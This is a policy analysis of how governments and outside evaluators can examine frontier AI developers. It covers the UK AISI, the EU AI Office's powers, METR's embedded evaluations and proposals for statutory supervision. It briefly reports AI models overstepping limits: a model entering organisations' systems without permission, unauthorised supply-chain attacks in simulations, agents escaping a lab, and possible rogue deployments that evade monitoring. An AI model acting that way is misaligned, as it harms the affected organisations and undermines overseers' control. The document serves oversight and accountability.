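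Officials understandably wanted American defenders to have a head start in repairing the flaws the model could find in American systems, but keeping it from a few British testers does little to achieve that, unless officials feared that AISI would leak the model or that Britain would use it for its own operations. It also deprived the Americans of a second team that might notice what theirs had missed.

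The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, the exact time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. AISI was without access to Mythos 5.1 for longer, because Anthropic had withheld that model by 9 September at the latest. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month, although the other reports name only Mythos 5.1. The Straits Times, relaying the Telegraph's story, described the change as permission for developers to share models early, which they were still not obliged to do.

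AISI lost access without anyone breaking an agreement, because Anthropic's memorandum doesn't promise access to any models. The American request was just as informal, but the US had more influence because it could threaten a penalty and Britain had nothing comparable. In June the US had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's models, and the company had good reason to avoid a repeat.

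Cooperation between the two governments was no protection either. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK government, both had pledged to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI and to improve their understanding of the most advanced models. The institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

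Even a short interruption can make AISI miss its chance to test a model before release. A thorough attempt to break the safeguards takes several weeks, and if American agencies use their full 30-day window, a developer in a hurry may launch before AISI has finished. AISI also has a new reason to consider how the US government will react to what it publishes. There is no sign that this has made it timid. Four days after Politico's story, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models.

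### What British bank supervisors can demand

Britain's bank supervisors have legal powers to gather information, mainly under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, so they don't have to rely on goodwill. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' financial safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets. Levies on firms pay for both.

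Section 165 lets either regulator send a firm a written notice demanding particular documents or information by a reasonable deadline. The regulator must reasonably need them for its work under the Act. If a firm refuses without a good excuse, a court can punish it as if it were in contempt. Knowingly giving the regulator false information is a crime. With a similar power, AISI could have ordered Anthropic to produce its internal tests of Mythos 5.1, even if the memorandum between them did not cover those tests.

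Under section 166, a regulator can also order a report from an outside expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person". The firm can hire the expert if the regulator has nominated or approved them, or the regulator can appoint the expert itself and charge the firm. Accountants and other advisers who have worked for the firm on the matter must give the expert reasonable help.

This would suit an AI tester with many questions and few staff. If AISI doubted that a developer's filters would stop someone getting help with a pathogen, it could make the developer pay a biosecurity laboratory to check. The laboratory might hope for future work from the developer, so AISI would need to control which laboratory was chosen and see the draft report before the developer could press for changes. A full report can take months, which is too slow for one launch, so this kind of review would work better for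 things that persist from model to model, such as the security of the developer's servers or the quality of its own testing.

The Act protects firms in return. Section 348 forbids the regulators, their staff and skilled persons to disclose confidential information about a firm's affairs unless both the person who supplied it and the person it concerns consent. The same duty binds anyone who gets the information from them. There are exceptions for official purposes, and regulators may publish summaries that don't identify a firm. Under section 352, breaking the rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

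American secrecy rules mainly restrict what the bank can do with a report, whereas the British offence mainly protects the bank's secrets by restraining officials. A developer deciding whether to show AISI its training methods would probably find such an offence more reassuring than a contract. AISI's staff can face prosecution under official secrets law, but that law covers subjects such as defence and intelligence rather than trade secrets in general.

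Section 348 also makes it easier to refuse a request under Britain's freedom of information law, which exempts anything that another statute forbids officials to disclose. Without such a ban, a department that wants to withhold a developer's commercial secrets may have to show that secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. Copying section 348 for AISI would encourage companies to share more but could hide a weak examination, as it can in banking, so Parliament would need to add a duty to publish at least a summary of each test.

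### Whether to legislate

The best argument for keeping AISI's testing voluntary is that companies may share more with a research partner than with a regulator. In July 2026 AISI described early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally to catch misbehaving models. Work like this depends on engineers explaining how their systems operate, and a company that feared a penalty might give AISI only what the law required. Voluntary testing can also begin without lawyers arguing over the wording of a notice. AISI's research may help it recruit people who wouldn't join a regulator, though Parliament could keep that advantage by giving the legal powers to another body and letting AISI do the tests.

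Bank supervision suggests that trust and compulsion conflict less than they seem to. Examiners seldom need to use their strongest powers, and bankers still talk to them informally. Part of the reason is that banks need things from their supervisors, such as licences and merger approvals, that AISI has no power to grant or refuse.

A harder problem is that most leading developers are American. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as a foreign bank needs permission to do regulated business there. A developer might respond by releasing the model later in Britain than elsewhere, leaving British customers waiting while attackers abroad already had it. A law would probably work best on companies with a lot to lose in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there, and OpenAI, which has announced plans to expand its London office.

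A statute would have helped in September 2026, because Anthropic could have told the White House that British law required it to share Mythos 5.1. It would have helped much less against the export controls in June, because a company caught between two legal commands would probably obey the government that could do it more harm. Britain would need a binding agreement with the United States to protect AISI's access from an American order, and the two countries' pledges of cooperation have not provided one.

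Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help British companies that test AI become trusted suppliers, set requirements for testing models used in critical infrastructure, and keep developing Inspect, its free testing software, which institutes in several countries already use. AISI could do all of this even if a developer stopped sending it models. But if it helped British testing companies, it would have a domestic industry to promote, as CAISI does, and might hesitate to criticise them.

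Parliament is moving towards compulsion faster than the government. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised the lack of a single body to coordinate AI regulation and called for immediate action. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and of any power to stop them.

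Narayan had told that committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham adopted the principle that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risks. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. The only bill his office named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As the government describes it, the bill would not give AISI a right to see a model.

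## The EU AI Office: a legal power to evaluate models

Unlike AISI, the European Union's AI Office has the legal power to demand a developer's documents and access to its models. It has had this power since 2 August 2026, and developers that refuse risk a fine. The power comes from the EU's AI Act, whose articles are reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. It is much clearer for models already on the European market than for unreleased ones, and the Office has not announced an evaluation of either.

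### Which models, and what their developers must do

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to such models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

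Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore add other models after considering their capabilities, number of users and access to tools, according to its guidance. The rules cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

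A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Office may hear of a model months before release. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

Before release, the developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the main ones as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The developer must also protect the model against theft, write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. After release, it must keep its risk assessment up to date and report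 serious incidents to the Office.

### From a question to a fine

| Article | What triggers it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The Act's scientific panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk group | The panel sends the Office an alert |
| 91 | The Commission needs information to check compliance, or the panel makes a justified request for some | A demand for documents or information |
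| 92 | The information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | An evaluation of the model |
| 93 | The Commission thinks a measure necessary and appropriate | A request to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | A developer breaks the rules or ignores a request, deliberately or through negligence | A fine |

If the Office suspects that a model's filters don't stop people from getting help with a dangerous pathogen, it could start with a discussion with the developer, called a "structured dialogue", and then formally request the company's own test results. Under *Article 91* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, the request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the developer must answer.

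If the results didn't provide enough information, the Office could test the filters itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office go straight to testing when investigating a systemic risk. It must consult the AI Board, where national governments are represented, but doesn't need the consent of the Board or the developer.

If the tests confirmed the suspicion, the Commission could ask the developer to strengthen the filters or take the model off the European market. A developer that ignored the request would risk a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows a settlement, in which the developer offers to reduce the risk and the Commission makes the offer binding. But the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after it has carried out an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern.

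The maximum fine in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual sales could owe up to €600 million.

The scientific panel gives the Office a source of warnings outside its own staff. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). An alert from the panel allows the Office to open an evaluation but doesn't require one.

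US bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath, but Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no such power over a developer's staff. An official who suspects that a written answer leaves out an embarrassing test result has to send another request or look for the problem in the model.

### As much access as an employee

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, also lets the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the tests.

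The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. That keeps the test questions secret, but would make it harder for the developer to trace a leak if a tester misused the access.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation for it. Before appointing one, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts the two have had over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, perhaps because most qualified people have worked with a developer. The developer can object to the choice but can't veto it.

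### What a developer can contest

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU law on product safety. An authority that takes a measure against a company must state its exact reasons and explain how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond first. In urgent cases, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. Anthropic had no comparable guarantee when the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

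Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents those findings cite, with other companies' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file in confidence. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, but each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

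The July regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens a case. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This is the closest thing it has to a power to stop a launch. But Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a developer would probably argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that is not in the Act.

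*Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets and source code. They may collect only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they have finished. The Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Unlike the American rules on bank examinations, Article 78 appears to leave developers free to discuss findings about their own models. A developer could therefore publish a finding it thought unfair, or take it to the White House.

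The Commission doesn't have to publish its evaluations. If it shelved one, the public might never know that the tests had taken place.

### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, asked how developers protect models from theft and monitor their use, and how much access they give outside evaluators. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

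The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer, the Hugging Face hack and a case in which an Anthropic model got into three organisations' systems without permission. Both companies had volunteered some documents, but the Office did not think these were enough, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

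In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92, any request for measures under Article 93 or any fine on a developer. This is weak evidence that it is reluctant to use these powers, since they are only four months old and asking for information is the natural first step. But its information requests do not show whether it would order a large American company to withdraw a product.

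The shortage of staff is a more immediate problem. In June the Office had more than 140 employees, with just over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 in late July. The OCC's division for large banks alone was many times bigger. Full access to a model's weights is little use without people who know what to look for, so the Office will probably depend heavily on outside experts. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who could tell it which documents to ask for.

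The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, but not the powers over general-purpose models. It also gave the Office more work. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office is now the only supervisor for most AI products that a company builds on its own model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The same small staff may therefore have to choose between investigating a chatbot's effects on consumers and testing a new model for dangerous abilities.

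### Why this is not approval before release

A developer doesn't need the Office's permission to release a model. The Act requires the developer to assess the risks first, but the developer decides whether it has done enough. The Office can challenge that decision later.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some outside checking. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

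Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early enough for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because the developer chooses the evaluator, this is a weaker safeguard than an evaluation by the Office.

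Signatories also write a report on each model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable, and attach any outside evaluations they have. They must send it to the Office by the time the model goes on sale in Europe, although the Office can accept a shorter interim report then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore learn of a serious weakness on launch day or afterwards. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

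Whether the Office can demand access to a model before release is disputed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Another clause exempts testing before release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers think this exemption puts such testing outside the Office's authority, including the tests from which agents escaped.

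Virkkunen disagrees. She told Reuters that the law covers a model's entire lifecycle (*EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, Dunya News). The best support for her view comes from one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets that recital to mean that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system to use. The exception for purely internal use doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a company that used such a model to write its own software before release might already be covered.

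But recitals help interpret a law's articles and cannot override them. Under the Act's definition, a company also puts a system into service for its own use only when it does so "in the Union", which might exclude use at an office in San Francisco. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act appears to mean planned trials, which would not include an agent's escape from a laboratory.

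The lawyers are therefore probably right about a model that a company develops and tests only in the United States and never offers to Europeans. Their argument is weaker once the company releases the model in Europe, because the Office can then demand records of the earlier tests. It may also be weaker for part of the Hugging Face incident. According to Stan, one of the two models involved was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI had continuing duties for it.

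Anthropic at first released Mythos 5.1, for example, only to selected American organisations. If no one in the EU could use it, Anthropic may not have placed it on the European market, and the Office would have had little more right to test it than AISI did. Developers can still give access voluntarily, and Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to an earlier Mythos model.

### An office inside the Commission

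The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission rather than a separate legal body, and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. Nothing in the Act stops a commissioner from delaying an evaluation or softening its conclusions, so the Office lacks the OCC's protection against interference in individual cases.

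The Office is better protected against pressure from developers than against pressure from its own superiors. Its access to models does not depend on developers' goodwill, and the EU budget pays for most of its work. The Omnibus introduces fees for checking certain high-risk products, but companies pay them to the outside bodies that do the checking.

Commissioners, however, want European companies to adopt AI. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, Virkkunen said one aim was to "make our businesses more competitive around the world". The Office itself organised a summit on the strategy in November 2026, according to the European Commission. An order to withdraw a model would disrupt the businesses the Commission had encouraged to use it. The Commission might also hesitate to act against a European developer, such as France's Mistral, that it hoped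 would compete with American ones.

Trade makes it harder for the Commission to act against American developers, because the Commission also negotiates trade agreements for all 27 member states and the Trump administration opposes international AI regulation. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, The New York Times found that commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, partly because of the economic and geopolitical consequences. That finding concerned general policy, and nobody has produced evidence that trade worries have blocked a particular case. The Commission has one advantage over an American agency, which is that the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government.

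Some of the strongest criticism comes from politicians who want the Act to work. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog. In November a group of non-profits, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals. They also wanted the EU to be able to independently check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

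Some technology companies make the opposite complaint, that the rules are already out of date. Virkkunen replies that lawmakers prepared for new dangers by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring, instead of listing particular technologies. This is a good defence of the Act's flexibility, but it doesn't answer the criticisms that the Office has too few staff and that the Act may not apply to models inside a laboratory.

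The scientific panel could make political delay harder to hide. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission. If the panel sent a formal alert, the Office would have to tell the AI Board about any measures it then took, so national governments would notice if the Office did nothing. The public might not notice, because the Act doesn't require the panel to publish its alerts in full. The Commission has not announced receiving one.

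## Private evaluators working inside AI companies

Developers already invite private evaluators to study unreleased models that the EU AI Office may have no right to see. Anthropic and OpenAI announced such arrangements in the autumn of 2026 and described the main terms. CAISI's agreements with the same two companies are secret, so the private evaluators' terms are some of the best public evidence of what a developer will accept from an outsider. A developer may accept less from a government, because an evaluator with no legal powers poses less risk to it than CAISI, which belongs to the same department as the officials who restricted Fable 5.

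### Six people at Anthropic

In a September 2026 essay, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. He pointed to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to six people from METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to resident bank examiners.

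Six evaluators from METR have company computers and a place to work at Anthropic. They can use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that working inside a company lets evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to employees.

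METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier arrangement that was much worse for METR, because it let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. They saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a report, because evaluators know about it while they write.

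On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that its evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate commercial interest, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

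METR also published a partial disagreement with Anthropic that day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR can publish findings that are awkward for its host. But the review came nearly four months after 15 July, too late to affect how Anthropic used the models that summer.

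### OpenAI's terms compared with Anthropic's

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
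|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | Anthropic, though METR can decline | OpenAI, though each assessor can decline |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Enough for a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | No veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay |
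| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none; the other three have no such shared rule |
| Termination | Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority | Depends on each private agreement |
| Effect on a release | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |

The biggest difference is probably the agreed scope. Unlike a bank examiner, an OpenAI assessor who finds a problem outside that scope would presumably need the company's permission to pursue it. In an earlier account of its outside testing, OpenAI described letting teams use their own methods, but that doesn't necessarily mean they could choose what to examine.

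The four groups OpenAI uses have different specialities, so one may notice what another has missed. OpenAI would also find it hard to dismiss the same criticism from all four. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than any of its other evaluators, which include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI has the right to ask an assessor to delay publication. The assessor can refuse, but one who hopes to be working there next year has a reason to agree. A warning published after a launch can't inform the public debate about whether to launch. A government that copied this term would need to set a maximum delay.

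METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for its research. A developer that cut METR off would therefore hurt its research as well as its risk assessments.

Anthropic pays Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The arrangement is in tension with Anthropic's stated view that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, about 20 times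 CAISI's annual budget.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Before it had a team at Anthropic, METR tried a procedure covering several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections, but had no right to approve it.

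METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected the danger to grow within months.

Meta took part even though it was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. METR got access to Meta's internal models without any legal power to require it, perhaps partly because all METR could do to Meta afterwards was publish its findings.

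The assessment covered each company over a month, whether or not it was about to release a model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for assessing risks from misbehaving AI than examining a single model at launch. An agent can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Bank examinations also follow a regular schedule, whereas the review under Executive Order 14409 begins shortly before a planned release.

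### Saying whether a redaction mattered

METR begins its reports with a statement of whether the company redacted anything and whether the redactions were important to the conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that no further redactions had been important except where noted. In the statement on Jurkovic and colleagues' review, it disclosed Anthropic's veto but reported no redactions. In the November statement, it warned that most of the best evidence was missing. Readers can therefore trust the three reports to different degrees without learning any company's secrets.

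The weakness is that METR decides what counts as important. In the spring, it let companies remove details that supported its main claims, and it did not mark every removal. In March, METR used a more demanding method to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its evaluators read the unredacted report and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. A government inspector could do the same for any public report on a model.

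METR has disclosed what else the companies got in return for taking part in the Frontier Risk Report. Any of them could withdraw quietly before approving the disclosure of its information. METR also had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with developers.

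The most damaging of these concessions let companies withdraw without public disclosure. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to withdraw, and readers can't tell whether a fifth developer did. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Like resident bank examiners, embedded evaluators work on site, where they hear what employees are worried about and can compare a manager's account with the company's records. But the OCC's examiners have legal powers and can stay in a bank that wants them gone. METR's six evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation and cannot delay a release or compel the company to do anything.

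Gyges argues that this makes METR no meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges is right about the legal position but wrote a month before Anthropic announced that it had given up its veto. Publication gives an evaluator some influence even without legal authority. In a review that May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of a risk report that METR had criticised. This influence depends on the company caring about its reputation, and would be weakest when a delay would hurt the company most.

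Gyges also thinks METR is too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Some New York Fed examiners became deferential to banks that could not send them away, so the danger is probably greater for evaluators who work at a company's invitation. There is no public evidence that these ties have changed a METR finding, but METR's account of the spring report confirms that the need for good relations affected what it published.

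METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner, who may not publish a finding even if a superior has suppressed it. Secrecy is also harder to justify for AI developers than for banks, because AI developers have no depositors who might panic. The main reasons for secrecy are that details could help attackers or competitors.

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process behind the Frontier Risk Report, makes a stronger case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for anyone to "audit" a company's claims about it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence and debate it. Anthropic's redactions in November prevented much of that debate. Keeping bank examination reports secret does less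 harm, because bank examiners at least apply published definitions of capital and liquidity.

### Money, people and secrets

METR has more money than CAISI. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even so, Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who wrote that it and similar groups felt "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development. The writer said METR was struggling to keep up with its work, including building new tests and carrying out all the assessments that companies and governments had requested. More money would help, but six people still have to follow the research of a company whose own staff increasingly work through AI agents.

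Governments draw on the same small group of evaluators. METR is a partner of Britain's AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. A government that asked METR to check a developer's claims would get expertise, but METR's staff might already have judged those claims at the developer's invitation.

Evaluators who hold developers' secrets also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) described two near-misses that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. METR (2026) also says that it sorts information into six levels of secrecy, and that only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

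Working on Anthropic's computers should keep much of the most sensitive material off METR's own systems. It may also let the company see which files the evaluators open and what they write. The EU's rule on switching off such logging would help here.

### What governments could copy

CAISI could ask for several of these terms in its next agreements without a new law. The developer would give up any veto over publication, and every report would carry a redaction statement. Officials could work at the company for part of the year, using its equipment but with a private place to write. The developer would see a draft a week before publication and could correct errors. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted versions of most of these terms from METR, so if they refused CAISI, they would have to explain why a government tester should get less.

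Two changes would make the terms more useful to a government. Redactions should apply only to the public version, so that an official with the right clearance could still read all the evidence. Testers should also be free to announce a developer's withdrawal, so that a company could still leave but could not keep its departure secret.

A contract with a developer gives testers little protection from their own government. Administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing in June, and a promise from Anthropic not to veto reports would have made no difference. CAISI could promise in the contract to publish by a fixed date, but a developer unhappy with the findings would gladly release it from that promise. Congress would have to require publication by law to bind CAISI's superiors as well.

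Testers also need a statute to stay after a developer asks them to leave, demand answers from its staff, or delay a release over its objection. A compulsory levy to pay for evaluations would need one too. Developers could set up a voluntary shared fund so that none of them pays its own evaluator directly, but any of them could leave the fund after a bad report.

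## Proposals for a statutory AI supervisor

Lawyers, developers and members of Congress have proposed several laws that would give outsiders the power to examine AI developers in the United States. The proposals differ mainly in whether the examiners would be civil servants, an industry body under a government agency, or private firms licensed by the government.

### Civil servants with discretion

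Wills would have civil servants supervise AI developers. Developers that accepted supervision in return for permission to train large models would send these supervisors regular reports on their activities, safeguards and test results. The supervisors could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and interview staff at any level. At first they would mostly pass on good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

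Supervisors could also influence who gets a model first. If internal tests showed that a new model was unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, they could delay its public release until hospitals had fixed the flaws.

Wills wants officials to have this much discretion because many of the most serious risks are still speculative, and a detailed rule might be out of date within a year. But officials could use that discretion to treat companies arbitrarily, and companies might struggle to know how to comply. Wills also worries that supervisors will defer to companies that pay far better than the government, that their remit will spread to matters other regulators handle better, and that thieves will try to steal the secrets supervisors collect.

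In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the most doubtful, since Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had wide powers and plenty of information and still acted too late. Wills accepts that much depends on whom the agency hires, and hopes that the chance to wield public authority will attract people the salary would not.

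### Supervision between releases

A more intensive version of the idea is called dedicated continuous supervision. "Dedicated" officials work on one company for years and learn how it builds and tests its models, as the New York Fed's teams do with banks. "Continuous" means they receive information all the time, not only before a launch. They might have an automatic feed from the developer's monitoring of its AI agents, along with weekly reports and regular meetings with staff. They would occasionally investigate one subject in depth.

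The main argument for a statutory supervisor is that testing at release comes too late for some of the worst risks, as the Hugging Face attack showed. A developer's staff may use a new model for months, including to write code and train the next model, before anyone outside the company sees it. During that time the model could sabotage its successor or escape the company's control, or a spy could steal it. Developers can also prepare more easily for a fixed set of tests on a known date than for questions a supervisor could ask on any day about any part of the business.

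Supervision of this kind is expensive, but a government could afford it because there are only about five leading developers. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, and AI supervisors could do the same, visiting developers only when they needed to inspect a model's weights.

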